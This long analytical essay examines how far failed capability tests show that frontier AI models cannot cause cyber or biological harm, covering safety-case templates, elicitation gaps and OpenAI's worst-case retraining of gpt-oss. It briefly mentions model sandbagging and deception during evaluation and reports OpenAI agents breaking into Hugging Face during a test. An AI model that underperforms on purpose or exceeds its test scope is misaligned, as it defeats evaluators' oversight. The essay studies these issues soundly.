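Some tasks are so long that a model would almost never complete them in testing, whether or not it posed a real risk. In 2024 Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind divided such tasks into milestones and started the model from a prepared position before each. On the four-milestone "Implement paper" task, from a set of self-proliferation tests, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Ultra both failed all ten unaided runs at every milestone. The researchers reported an upper bound of less than 1 in 2,700 on the probability of completing the whole task in one go.

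Ten failures at a single milestone are much weaker evidence than this figure suggests. At the 97.5% confidence level that Phuong and colleagues used, the zero-success formula gives an upper limit of 31% on the chance of passing one milestone. The whole-task figure is so small because it is calculated by multiplying the chances of passing each of the four milestones.

Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, asked how many attempts the same record would cover if the chance of completing the task stayed below 1%. They counted each try at a milestone as one attempt. If every failure sends the model back to the beginning, the record covers 185 attempts. If the model keeps its progress, the record covers only 10, because the model needs four successes in total rather than four in a row.

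Both figures assume that the chance of passing a milestone in real use is never higher than it was in the test, whatever has happened before. This could easily be wrong, because a model that has worked its own way to the third milestone may understand the situation better than one that testers placed there, and a single insight might help it through several milestones. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues say that their audit does not test this assumption, and cite earlier work by Højmark and colleagues finding that milestone methods can understate how often models complete whole tasks.

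### What the arithmetic leaves out

The zero-success bound assumes that trials are independent, but test prompts often come in families of near-copies. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of trials by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the size of each family and *ρ* measures how closely results within a family resemble one another. Kaur gives the example of families of 25 with a *ρ* of 0.1, where each prompt counts as about 0.29 of an independent one. At that rate, 300 failures count as about 88, and the upper limit rises from 1% to about 3.3%. The correction is approximate, and it helps little if all the failures had the same cause, such as a broken software tool, because 300 such runs provide no more evidence about the model than one.

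It can also be unclear what counts as a trial. The model card for Anthropic's Claude 2 reported harmful responses to four of 328 prompts, but Kaur notes that the company had sampled five responses to each prompt. Readers can therefore use the card to estimate how many prompts can produce a harmful response, but not how many responses are harmful. In Kaur's view, an expert who asks a hundred questions, choosing each based on the last answer, has run only one trial.

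Test tasks may also differ from what an attacker would try, and the zero-success bound applies only to tasks like those in the test. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, notes that testers cannot directly observe whether an amateur could build a biological weapon with a model's help, so they use substitutes such as multiple-choice questions. Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, in *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, study when a limited set of tests can support a claim about a whole family of tasks. They find that when a model has to perform in several environments, the number of tests needed depends on a statistical measure of how much the environments differ. Applying that result to misuse would require some description of the environments attackers will choose, which testers usually lack.

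Even a good bound may be too loose for a model with many users. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that evaluations typically use hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. If a model succeeds at a dangerous task once in 100,000 attempts, 299 trials will produce no successes more than 99% of the time, but a million attempts will produce about ten. Most queries are harmless, so the relevant number is how many times people attempt the dangerous task.

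A rare success also helps an attacker more if they can recognise it. An attacker can test whether a program breaks into a computer, so they can have a model write a hundred versions and keep one that works. With a 1% success rate, that gives a 63% chance of at least one success. Someone who gets a hundred different answers to a biology question may not know which is right, which makes a 1% success rate much less useful to them.

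### Lower bounds and upper bounds

In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) raise the more basic objection that evaluations can set lower bounds on capability but not upper bounds. A success shows that a model can do at least that task. A failure is less informative because there is no principled way to tell whether better elicitation would have produced a success, and a model may also learn a missing skill from material in its prompt.

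In their main example, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of a set of buffer overflows, a common kind of memory error in software. When a project called Naptime gave it a new set-up, the same model exploited 71% at the first attempt and all of them when allowed several. More trials with the original set-up would have made the 5% estimate more precise without revealing that the model could do better.

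This is consistent with the zero-success bound, which applies to one model in one set-up on one family of tasks. Barnett and Thiergart accept predictions of that kind, but they deny that a low test score shows how the model will do with other tools and methods.

The objection does not apply equally to every capability, because some limits follow from how a model is built. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) gives the example of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model whose architecture and training data show that it cannot process audio. Someone could attach a transcription program, but that would change the system rather than the model. The conclusion about GPT-2 does not come from failed trials, so it does not affect the claim about behavioural tests.

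The objection is also weaker when a model is far from being able to do the task. *Safety Cases* (2024) considers GPT-2 unlikely to cause a catastrophe, but warns that later tools could make AI systems dangerous, so it asks developers to show a large margin of safety. GPT-4 Turbo was already good at programming before Naptime gave it better tools. A model that cannot write a working ten-line program is much less likely to make a similar gain from better tools, so failed tests of such a model seem to be reasonably strong evidence that it cannot do the task.

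Barnett and Thiergart's argument is most convincing for long, open-ended tasks that a model could approach in many ways, and for models that already have most of the skills involved. Most frontier models fit that description, but Harbour does not. The argument is therefore strongest against exempting the models that compute thresholds are mainly meant to catch.

### Bounds good enough for a decision

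A regulator does not need to know the most that a model could ever do. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, treats a capability evaluation as an upper bound for particular models in a particular deployment. For misuse, the testers (the red team) stand in for the attackers, so the bound is sound if the testers are at least as capable. The paper's example is a red team of 100 full-time contractors, who would outnumber the likely pool of lone terrorists and would probably be more skilled. If better tools appear while the model is still on the developer's servers, the team can repeat the tests with them. But no red team can stand in for everyone who might improve an open-weight model over the following years.

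Barnett and Thiergart accept this reasoning in principle for misuse. But they think it extremely likely that current evaluations overlook important routes to harm or fail to draw out what a model can do, and they doubt that testers can match a hostile state. The disagreement is therefore mainly about how good the testers are and whether they have tried the further training and tools that a determined attacker would use. The objection is harder to answer for a model acting on its own, because it might use abilities that no human tester had managed to draw out.

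Developers can allow for some of this uncertainty by acting before a model reaches the dangerous level. Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes alert thresholds set low enough that a model below them is unlikely to reach a critical level before the next round of tests. The company uses a negative result to decide how long it can wait, not to conclude that the model will never have the capability. Barnett and Thiergart argue that a dangerous ability could appear at the same time as the weaker skills expected to precede it, so there may be no early warning.

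The amount of evidence needed also depends on how bad a mistake would be. Kaur considers a regulator who thinks releasing an unsafe model would be a hundred times worse than delaying a safe one. If the regulator starts with even odds that the model is unsafe, the evidence should reduce those odds a hundredfold. This takes 915 clean trials if an unsafe model has a harm rate of 1% and a safe one has half that, or 9,204 if both rates are ten times lower. If the regulator thinks releasing an unsafe model would be only ten times worse, perhaps because the model is on the developer's servers and an exemption would be easy to withdraw, 458 clean trials would be enough at the original rates.

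## The inability argument and the British template for cyber risk

A model's failures on a test show little about its safety unless the test resembles what attackers do and the testers tried hard enough. In other dangerous industries, engineers set out assumptions like these in a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces the formal safety case to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965. Engineers are supposed to keep the document up to date from early design until the system is retired.

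*Safety Cases*, by Clymer and colleagues, describes four kinds of argument that an AI developer might put in a safety case. In an inability argument, the developer claims that its model could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even if someone ran it on unmonitored servers with plenty of computing power. The other kinds are control (safeguards would stop the model), trustworthiness (the model could do the harm but reliably won't) and deference (credible AI advisers judge the model safe). An inability argument could help a provider contest the European presumption, but a control argument could not, because the Commission does not accept safeguards as grounds for exemption.

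*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024), a British paper, gives the most detailed published template for an inability argument. It sets out how a developer could argue that its model lacks dangerous hacking abilities. The researchers worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, and the UK government's AI Safety Institute, renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025. They chose cyberattacks because researchers understand the threats relatively well. The template describes no real model, and a developer would have to fill in the evidence. But the institute notes in *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments* that anyone who uses capability tests to show that a system is safe is already making this argument implicitly.

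### From the top claim to a test score

The template's top claim is that deploying the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Goemans and colleagues deliberately do not define "unacceptable" with a number. They argue that nobody can yet evaluate a numerical risk limit reliably, so tying test scores to one would suggest rigour that does not exist. They also leave it to others to decide how much risk is acceptable.

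Goemans and colleagues then divide cyberattacks into conventional ones, which use known techniques, and novel ones, which nobody has seen yet. A developer can't test for novel attacks, so this half of the argument relies not on inability but on a promise to watch for new attacks, revise the safety case and take the model offline quickly if necessary. They concede that harm could arrive faster than monitoring could detect it, and that developers have strong incentives not to withdraw a product. If the model is open-weight, its developer can't withdraw it at all.

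For conventional attacks, the developer lists threat scenarios, each combining an attacker, a method and a target. The attackers range from a novice with no technical skill to a well-resourced state. The developer has to test at least the easiest scenarios, those in which the least sophisticated abilities could cause unacceptable harm. If the model can't help with those, it probably can't help with harder ones either.

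Goemans and colleagues work through one scenario in full, in which a technically minded amateur finds and exploits flaws in critical national infrastructure, such as energy or water systems.

| Step | What the developer claims | What could support it |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario | The model cannot raise the amateur to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice" | Threat research by recognised authorities, or outside review of the developer's own |
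| Proxy tasks | Failure on two sets of hacking puzzles implies failure in the scenario | Expert opinion and experiments |
| Threshold | The pass mark matches what an apprentice can do | Scores of real people at each skill level |
| Test format | The formats cover the ways an attacker might use the model | Expert advice |
| Result | The model stayed below the pass mark | Scores and independent review |
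| Effort | Testers did not miss an ability | Records of elicitation, further training and audits |

The puzzles are capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver has to break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden string of characters. A computer can mark them by checking whether the solver has the string.

The amateur is someone like a data analyst who has no security training and can spend up to $1,000 and several weeks. An apprentice has one to three years of professional security experience. Suppose analysts with a search engine solve 5 of 50 puzzles on average, apprentices solve 20, and analysts with the model solve 9. The claim holds because the analysts are still far below the apprentices, even though they nearly doubled their score with the model. Goemans and colleagues define uplift as reaching a higher tier of attacker, so smaller gains don't count. They acknowledge that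 future work should also cover attacks that become larger or more frequent without becoming more skilled.

The template allows for automated tests as well as tests of people chatting with the model, because an attacker with some technical skill could build the model into an agent that works through the task by itself. Modest elicitation may be enough for a scenario involving an amateur, but for one involving a state, testers need to use the best available methods, including further training on worked examples, until more effort brings little improvement. Even then, a state may have a private collection of software flaws to train the model on, so Goemans and colleagues suggest setting the pass mark low enough to allow for this.

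For this scenario, the argument works only if the developer is right about the choice of scenarios, the puzzles, the pass mark, the test formats, the scoring, the testers' effort and the absence of sandbagging. If each of those seven judgements had a 95% chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance that all were right would be about 70%. The other 30% is the chance that the safety case fails to establish what the developer thinks it does, not the chance that the model is dangerous, since a harmless model can have a faulty safety case. Goemans and colleagues treat each claim as true or false, but they propose attaching probabilities in later work.

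### Where the argument can break

A developer may leave out a scenario that matters. Governments keep some attack methods secret, so a developer may not know about them unless it works with national security agencies. A developer that tests the easiest scenarios also assumes that what is easy for people is easy for models. A model might be bad at something a beginner can do but good at something experts find slow and tedious, in which case its failure in the easy scenario would be little evidence that it would fail in the hard one.

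Every scenario in the template also has a human attacker. Goemans and colleagues described AI systems acting autonomously as a speculative threat that might need to be added later. In 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. A safety case about helping amateurs after deployment would not have covered this, because no amateur was involved and the agents were still in testing.

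If proxy tasks are harder than real attacks, a model can fail them and still be useful to an attacker, so the failure is falsely reassuring. Failure on easier tasks is strong evidence of inability, but models soon stop failing them. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 27% on one capture-the-flag exercise in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% that November. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company had retired its internal capture-the-flag test by September 2026 because models had become too good for it to be informative.

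A high score can also exaggerate a model's ability. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can exploit known flaws in part of a web browser, but OpenAI suspects that it memorized some of them during training. On a version containing only recently disclosed flaws, it succeeded 31.5% of the time. This error is fairly harmless in an inability argument because it makes the model look more dangerous than it is. Underestimating a model's ability is more worrying, and Goemans and colleagues note that commercial pressure could tempt evaluators to choose tasks their model does badly.

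The pass mark is only as reliable as the human scores used to set it. Volunteers in an experiment may be less persistent than criminals, and they work under different constraints. Goemans and colleagues accept that a lack of reliable human data makes an inability case less credible.

A model's abilities can also change after release. Clymer and colleagues give the example of a model that cannot help develop a biological weapon at first, but can work out the missing steps after further training on hundreds of conversations with biology professors. Users may also give a model better tools or train it themselves. OpenAI trained a model specially for security research and, in *GPT‑6 Cyber*, describes it as a major leap at finding and fixing vulnerabilities.

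Clymer and colleagues therefore recommend that a safety case cover a fixed period, after which the developer must have the system reassessed. They rate inability arguments "weak" on scalability, meaning their usefulness for much more powerful systems. They reason that an AI system able to automate half of all cognitive work would probably also have some dangerous abilities.

### A prediction from early 2025

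The AI Security Institute says that confidence in its template's argument should decrease as test results approach the threshold. If the threshold is 20 puzzles, a model that solves 3 and a model that solves 18 both fall below it and pass. If the testers set the threshold a few puzzles too high, or failed to draw out a little of the models' ability, the conclusion would still hold for the weaker model but might not for the stronger one. The institute considers the template a good argument for systems with low enough capabilities, but expects developers of stronger systems to need evidence about safeguards too.

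In early 2025, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research predicted that "inability arguments will fail over the next year". Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* reported the prediction and pointed to how quickly models were mastering new tests. Researchers released one set of biology questions in July 2024, and by September an OpenAI model scored 75% on part of it, compared with about 79% for human experts.

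Shlegeris's prediction was about right for hacking. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework classifies dangerous abilities, and its top two levels are High and Critical. A model with High cyber capability removes obstacles to large-scale hacking, for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. In December 2025, OpenAI said it was planning as though each new model could reach that level. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), published in March, roughly a year after the prediction, describes the company's first general-purpose model with safeguards for High cyber capability.

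OpenAI then moved its inability arguments up a level, to Critical. A model reaches Critical if, for example, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. OpenAI kept GPT-5.6 Sol, released later in 2026, below Critical because the model could not carry out complete attacks by itself in testing. But in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capability for its next major model, Astra, and it released Astra with that rating on 3 September.

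The evidence for Astra's rating included long runs in which OpenAI's experts supervised the model but gave it no ideas. Astra took 29 hours to break through the defences of a browser version that lacked some of the usual protections, and another 12 to adapt the attack to the official release. But *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a security company that also tested the model, reports no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. The two companies may mean different things by "hardened". Still, someone making a safety case from Irregular's tests alone might have concluded that Astra was below Critical, while OpenAI's own tests suggested it had reached that level.

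Government testers later found a similar jump. AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. Both Astra models broke into it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, the fastest of which took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. This implies, with 95% confidence, a success rate above 78% on that task. However, the testers had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a set-up error gave the model a head start.

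GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on the government network are consistent with OpenAI's rating of the model below Critical. But these results also show that such a rating applies only to a particular model, and that its successor may need a different one within months.

### Who still argues inability in late 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November 2026 and rated both Critical for cybersecurity, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). The case for releasing a model with that rating has to rest on safeguards and the model's behavior.

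Anthropic had already reached a similar position by June 2026, when it announced that its Mythos-class models "have reached a threshold where they present significant risks". It had released the first of them, Claude Mythos Preview, only to a limited group of cyber defenders and providers of critical software. Claude Fable 5, which it released more widely, uses the same underlying model as the more restricted Mythos 5, with classifiers that detect attempts to use it for hacking. In Clymer and colleagues' terms, this is a control argument, because the underlying model has the ability to hack and the classifiers are meant to stop people from using that ability.

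The clearest remaining inability claim concerns GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which are less capable than GPT-6 Astra. On 22 September, OpenAI rated both High but below Critical. On the recently disclosed browser flaws, Sol succeeded at most 5.5% of the time and Luna never did. In another test, Sol and Luna each broke into one of 22 targets, while Astra broke into ten. OpenAI also argued that Sol was not clearly better than GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had already rated below Critical.

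This is reasonable evidence of a gap between the models, but it has some weaknesses. OpenAI mentions only automated tests for Sol and Luna, whereas some of the most striking evidence about Astra came from the long runs that experts supervised. An inability argument needs an upper bound on what a model can do, but OpenAI describes its evaluations as a lower bound. And eight weeks later, the next model in the Sol line was rated Critical.

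The claim is also much narrower than "no elevated risk". OpenAI rates Sol and Luna as High, which accepts that they could make large-scale hacking easier. Their inability to reach Critical might justify lighter safeguards than Astra's, but it would be a poor reason to exempt them from testing and reporting.

### Models that could still use the argument

The argument should still work for some models above a compute threshold, provided they are far enough behind. An old model, for example, may have taken more than 10^25 FLOP to train and still be much worse at hacking than today's models. Its developer would have to repeat the tests with current tools, though, because new tools can improve a model's results, as Naptime did for GPT-4 Turbo.

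The choice of baseline also matters for old models. Goemans and colleagues assume that even their least skilled attackers have access to commercial AI models, but they suggest measuring unaided skill with internet search alone. The gap between these baselines mattered less in 2024. In late 2026, an old model may add nothing for someone who has the best commercial models and still help someone who has only a search engine. A developer that relies on the comparison with commercial models is arguing about marginal risk rather than inability.

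Specialised models are harder to judge. A developer's argument that it never trained its model to hack is weak evidence, because a model that has learned to program well may have learned much of what it needs to find flaws in programs. Anthropic reported in July 2026 that it had not trained Claude Opus 5 specifically for cyber tasks, and that any skill the model had there probably came from general improvement. The argument is more plausible for a model trained mostly on material unrelated to software, if that model still counts as general-purpose.

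The inability argument probably works best for inefficiently trained models such as Harbour, the invented translation model. If Harbour solved none of the easiest puzzles even after further training, its publisher would have a strong case that the model could not help an amateur attack a power station.

But the template's list of attack methods also includes spear phishing, in which an attacker uses personal details to trick someone into revealing sensitive information. Harbour writes decent letters in forty languages, so it might well help a fraudster who speaks only one of them. Its failures on programming puzzles would not rule this out, and its publisher would have to test for it separately. If Harbour did help, the publisher could no longer use the inability argument for phishing and would have to argue that the added risk was acceptable, perhaps because free translation tools already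 provide the same help.

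## Elicitation gaps and OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

A model can fail a test because it lacks an ability or because the testers did too little to draw that ability out, and the score is the same either way. Anyone who argues from low scores therefore needs evidence of how hard the testers tried. OpenAI tried unusually hard with gpt-oss, an open-weight model it released in August 2025. Before the release, the company trained a version to be as dangerous as possible to see what an attacker might get from the model.

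### Why a capable model may score badly

Testers may allow too few attempts. A model that solves a certain puzzle 5% of the time has a 46% chance of solving it at least once in twelve tries.

The model may also lack tools that real users would give it, such as a terminal for running programs. Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, adds that models sometimes give up early or put an answer in the wrong format, both of which users can fix.

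Inference computation, the computation used to run a model rather than train it, also affects test results. Testers usually limit it by capping the number of tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. A model that hits the cap halfway through a task may score zero, the same as a model that could not start it.

A model's refusals can look like inability. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues report in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) that the released version of gpt-oss scored zero on a set of long questions about biological threats because it refused to answer them. After OpenAI trained the model further, it beat the approximate expert score of 20%, partly because it had gained ability and partly because it no longer refused. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) recommends that people step in during small tests to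 clear refusals and technical faults, since the aim is to find the best a model can do.

Testers who examine only the released version also miss what further training could add. This matters most for open-weight models.

### How far one model's score can move

The AI Security Institute (AISI) has reported some of the largest recent gains. It estimates the length of hacking task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes 80% of the time. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the token cap from 2.5 million to 50 million increased this estimate from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours for one recent model, and from roughly 2 hours to 14 for the best models.

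Most attackers could afford a 50-million-token run. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with Irregular, reports an average cost of around $10 and a maximum below $60. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solvable only after the cap rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million. Success rates rose by roughly the same number of percentage points each time the token budget doubled. If a model goes from 5% at 2 million tokens to 30% at 50 million, which AISI considers possible, each doubling adds a little over five points.

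The effect is much smaller in some fields. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models far more tokens than usual on five benchmarks outside hacking and let the models submit answers repeatedly.

| Benchmark | Field | Usual limit (tokens) | Raised limit (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
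| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench | Software | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | Medicine | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The software gains are small partly because the usual token limits are already generous. AISI reports that raising the budget from 1 million tokens to 10 million improved results on the same two software benchmarks by about 25%. HealthBench's usual limit is very small, but all six models stopped improving within it. AISI suggests that extra computation helps most where a model can check its own work, for example by running a program.

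On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25 points when the models received feedback on whether each answer was right, but only 9 when they didn't. An attacker who can see whether an exploit works is closer to the first case.

Newer models generally reached higher scores at large budgets, so testing with a fixed budget may understate each new generation's capabilities by more than the last. A provider that reuses last year's test settings could report a reassuring score mainly because the settings are out of date.

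Scoring rules can affect results as much as computation. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, according to Stein-Perlman. The score rose to about 0.72 when the company recalculated it to credit several attempts. In another case, Anthropic reported 0.21 for Claude Sonnet 3.6 on part of a research benchmark. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had previously got 0.51 from the same model. Anthropic cautioned that the two scores were not directly comparable, so elicitation may not explain the whole difference.

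Some low scores are still informative. If a model's results stop improving as the budget grows, a lack of computation is no longer a good explanation for its failures. Claude Sonnet 4.5 levelled off on The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network, and McFadyen and colleagues think it had probably reached the limit of its ability. Better tools might still have helped. The publisher of Harbour, the invented translation model, could make its case much stronger by showing that the model's scores stay near zero however many tokens and attempts it is allowed.

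### A critique of three companies' reports

Stein-Perlman runs AI Lab Watch, a website about AI companies' safety practices. The June 2025 critique covered reports from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic on models including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. Its main complaint was that the companies usually did not explain why their results indicated safety, and its second was weak elicitation.

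OpenAI's o3 did well on one of four biology tests and matched or beat human experts on the other three. Stein-Perlman thought these results suggested that o3 was dangerous, and OpenAI did not explain why it had concluded otherwise. Google DeepMind published results from six multiple-choice biology tests without human scores for comparison, and did not say what result would change its conclusion. Its hacking scores looked low enough to suggest safety, but it gave no threshold for those either.

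Anthropic repeatedly noted that Claude Sonnet 4 was less capable than Claude Opus 4, which it thought might be dangerous. But, as with the EU's exemption test, a model that is less capable than a dangerous one can still be dangerous. Anthropic had also said one biology test was too easy to rule out danger in an earlier model. For Claude 4, it reported only that its models were below the threshold on that test, without repeating the warning.

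The evidence on elicitation is thinner. Stein-Perlman calls the examples "cherry-picked" because the companies published too little for a systematic analysis. The examples show that large errors happen, but not how common they are.

Bad reasoning can also lead to a correct conclusion. Stein-Perlman cites Meta's hacking tests, apparently those in the Naptime case, on which a model did far better when other researchers repeated them. Stein-Perlman accepts that the model was not dangerous but argues that Meta was wrong to think its tests had shown this.

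None of the three companies appears to have replied publicly. One reader defended very high thresholds, arguing that benchmarks exaggerate models' practical usefulness because they don't test long-term memory or continuous learning. The point about benchmarks is reasonable, but using it to justify high thresholds would need evidence for each danger, which the companies had not offered. Stein-Perlman also doubted that evaluation results had much effect on companies' decisions.

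### What later reports changed

Later reports addressed the complaint about elicitation better than the complaint about explanation. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares what eight companies disclosed. Anthropic's report on Claude Sonnet 4.5 described giving the model repeated attempts, tools and better prompts, and testing a version trained not to refuse. OpenAI's report on GPT-5 mentioned similar methods but did not specify which evaluations used each one. The institute found no mention of elicitation in the material it reviewed from Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba.

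A report that mentions several attempts at a task may not explain how the company scored them. On one software test of gpt-oss, OpenAI ran each task four times and reported the average. Averaging makes the score more precise, but it doesn't give full credit for a task that the model solves only once.

Other reviewers still found gaps. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) calls for more openness where reporting was still limited. In March 2026 AISI found that some organisations disclosed their token and time limits, but not consistently. OpenAI's September 2026 report on GPT-6 Astra was more informative because it included long expert-supervised runs and stated that evaluations give a lower bound.

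In 2025, METR asked OpenAI for clear criteria for rating a model High. OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but it did not share them. Outsiders could see the scores and some expert baselines, but not the rule OpenAI used to turn them into a rating.

Academic papers have a similar problem. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a claim about a model's capability is really a claim about one test configuration if it omits how the researchers elicited that capability. A provider that cites published studies as evidence would have to check which tools and settings those studies used.

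### What the Code of Practice asks for

The EU's Code of Practice addresses both complaints. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary of Appendix 3.2 of the Safety and Security chapter, signatories must use at least state-of-the-art elicitation methods that minimise under-elicitation and deception by the model. The methods must match the abilities of people who might misuse the model and how the provider expects customers to use it. Examples include more inference computation, better tools and prompts, and further training.

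The *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) states that appropriate measures will often have to be at least state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the systemic risk. Harbour's publisher might hope to use this exception. A simple test of hacking ability might be enough for a model that cannot write a ten-line program, but it would rarely be conclusive for a model near the frontier.

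Signatories must also send the AI Office a report on each model. The report must describe how they elicited the model's abilities, compare its scores with human scores where those exist, and include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The Code also requires a safety margin that allows for under-elicitation. These rules would give the regulator much of what Stein-Perlman wanted, though the public may see less.

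A provider contesting its classification does not have to meet the Code's elicitation requirements, but the Commission could reasonably treat a request with weaker elicitation as insufficiently substantiated.

### What OpenAI wanted to know about gpt-oss

*Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) argues that developers should do their elicitation before release if they will have no control over the model afterwards. OpenAI had done this for gpt-oss-120b, the larger of its two gpt-oss models. It wanted to know how capable attackers could make the model, and whether releasing it would give them something they could not already get.

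For its worst-case test, OpenAI further trained gpt-oss in biology and cybersecurity. It assumed an attacker who had technical expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars but could not build a comparable model from scratch. It left out AI self-improvement because it thought the model was too far below the High level for modest further training to matter.

The model was probably below both compute thresholds. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that training took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips. At the chip's peak speed in common 16-bit arithmetic, roughly 10^15 operations a second, this comes to about 7.6 × 10^24 FLOP, and real training runs are slower. The study therefore did not support a request for exemption, but a provider above a threshold could use the same kind of evidence.

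OpenAI compared the retrained model with three open-weight models from Chinese companies (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking) and with its own closed model o3, which it had already rated below High in both fields. In biology, a High rating means a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

### Results in biology and cybersecurity

The retrained model was strong on written biology questions and weaker at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

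| Biology test | Compared with human experts | Compared with o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Long questions about biological threats | Above the approximate baseline of 20% | Lower |
| Tacit knowledge, multiple choice | Above the 80th-percentile expert (63%), below the experts' consensus answers (80%) | One point higher |
| Errors in published procedures (ProtocolQA) | Below the median expert (42%) | Lower |
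| Errors in unpublished procedures | Below the 80th-percentile expert (36.4%) | Lower |

The retrained gpt-oss was generally the most capable of the open-weight models tested, though usually by a small margin. Wallace and colleagues found it about level with Kimi K2 on tacit knowledge and slightly better than DeepSeek's model on ProtocolQA. It was significantly better than all the other open models only on the unpublished procedures. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risk, ran four more tests, on which the retrained model averaged about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek's model.

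Further training made little difference to the model's hacking ability. On professional-level puzzles, the retrained model scored three points below o3, and its improvement over the original was within the margin of error. OpenAI estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of them. That many attempts might be practical for someone searching public code for flaws, but could expose an intruder on a live system.

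No model completed any of five simulated network attacks without help. OpenAI's description suggests that it ran each attack 30 times. If so, the failures rule out a success rate above about 9.5% with that set-up. But many of the model's failures in the hacking tests came from poor time management, trouble with tools and giving up too soon. Better tools might fix some of those problems, so the results are weaker evidence about what attackers could do later.

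OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that the retrained model had not reached High in either field. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add slightly to the biological capability already available, but would not substantially advance the frontier. These findings contributed to the decision to publish gpt-oss.

### How far outsiders could check the work

METR (2025) reviewed the methods before release and made 17 recommendations, of which OpenAI reported adopting nine. METR had marked six of the 17 as highly urgent, and judged that OpenAI had carried out five of those and partly addressed the sixth, which was to provide clear criteria for High capability.

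The review was narrow. OpenAI accepted only recommendations that it could implement within 14 business days, and METR did not assess whether releasing the model was wise. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval for its published account. METR removed one reference at OpenAI's request but kept its conclusions.

Even so, the review probably improved the evidence. OpenAI corrected an earlier version of ProtocolQA that had overstated the models' performance, and retested every model. It also added training material closer to that test, which made the retrained model's failure on it more informative.

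ProtocolQA mattered because o3 had beaten the expert baseline on the other three biology tests that METR considered. The case for rating o3 below High in biology therefore seems to have depended heavily on one skill. OpenAI later added the test on unpublished procedures, and o3 fell short there too, which supports the rating. But both tests measure how well a model finds mistakes in written procedures, and OpenAI did not publish its reasons for treating that skill as decisive.

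### Low risk or low added risk

The study supports two conclusions, one with better evidence than the other. The first is that gpt-oss was below High. The reasoning is that the retrained model was mostly weaker than o3, which OpenAI had rated below High. The comparison with o3 is fairly convincing, although SecureBio's tests found the two about equal. The rating of o3 is harder to accept on public evidence, since Stein-Perlman criticised that judgement among others and OpenAI has not published the criteria.

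A rating below High would not mean low risk. OpenAI can monitor o3's users and cut them off, but it cannot do either for people running gpt-oss on their own machines. gpt-oss could therefore pose more risk than o3 even if the two were equally capable.

The second conclusion, that gpt-oss added little to what was already available, has better support. OpenAI did not retrain the rival open models, so it probably underestimated what malicious users could do with them and overestimated how much gpt-oss added. That is the safer mistake, but if OpenAI failed to bring out everything gpt-oss could do, that would have the opposite effect. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was limited and their tools fairly simple.

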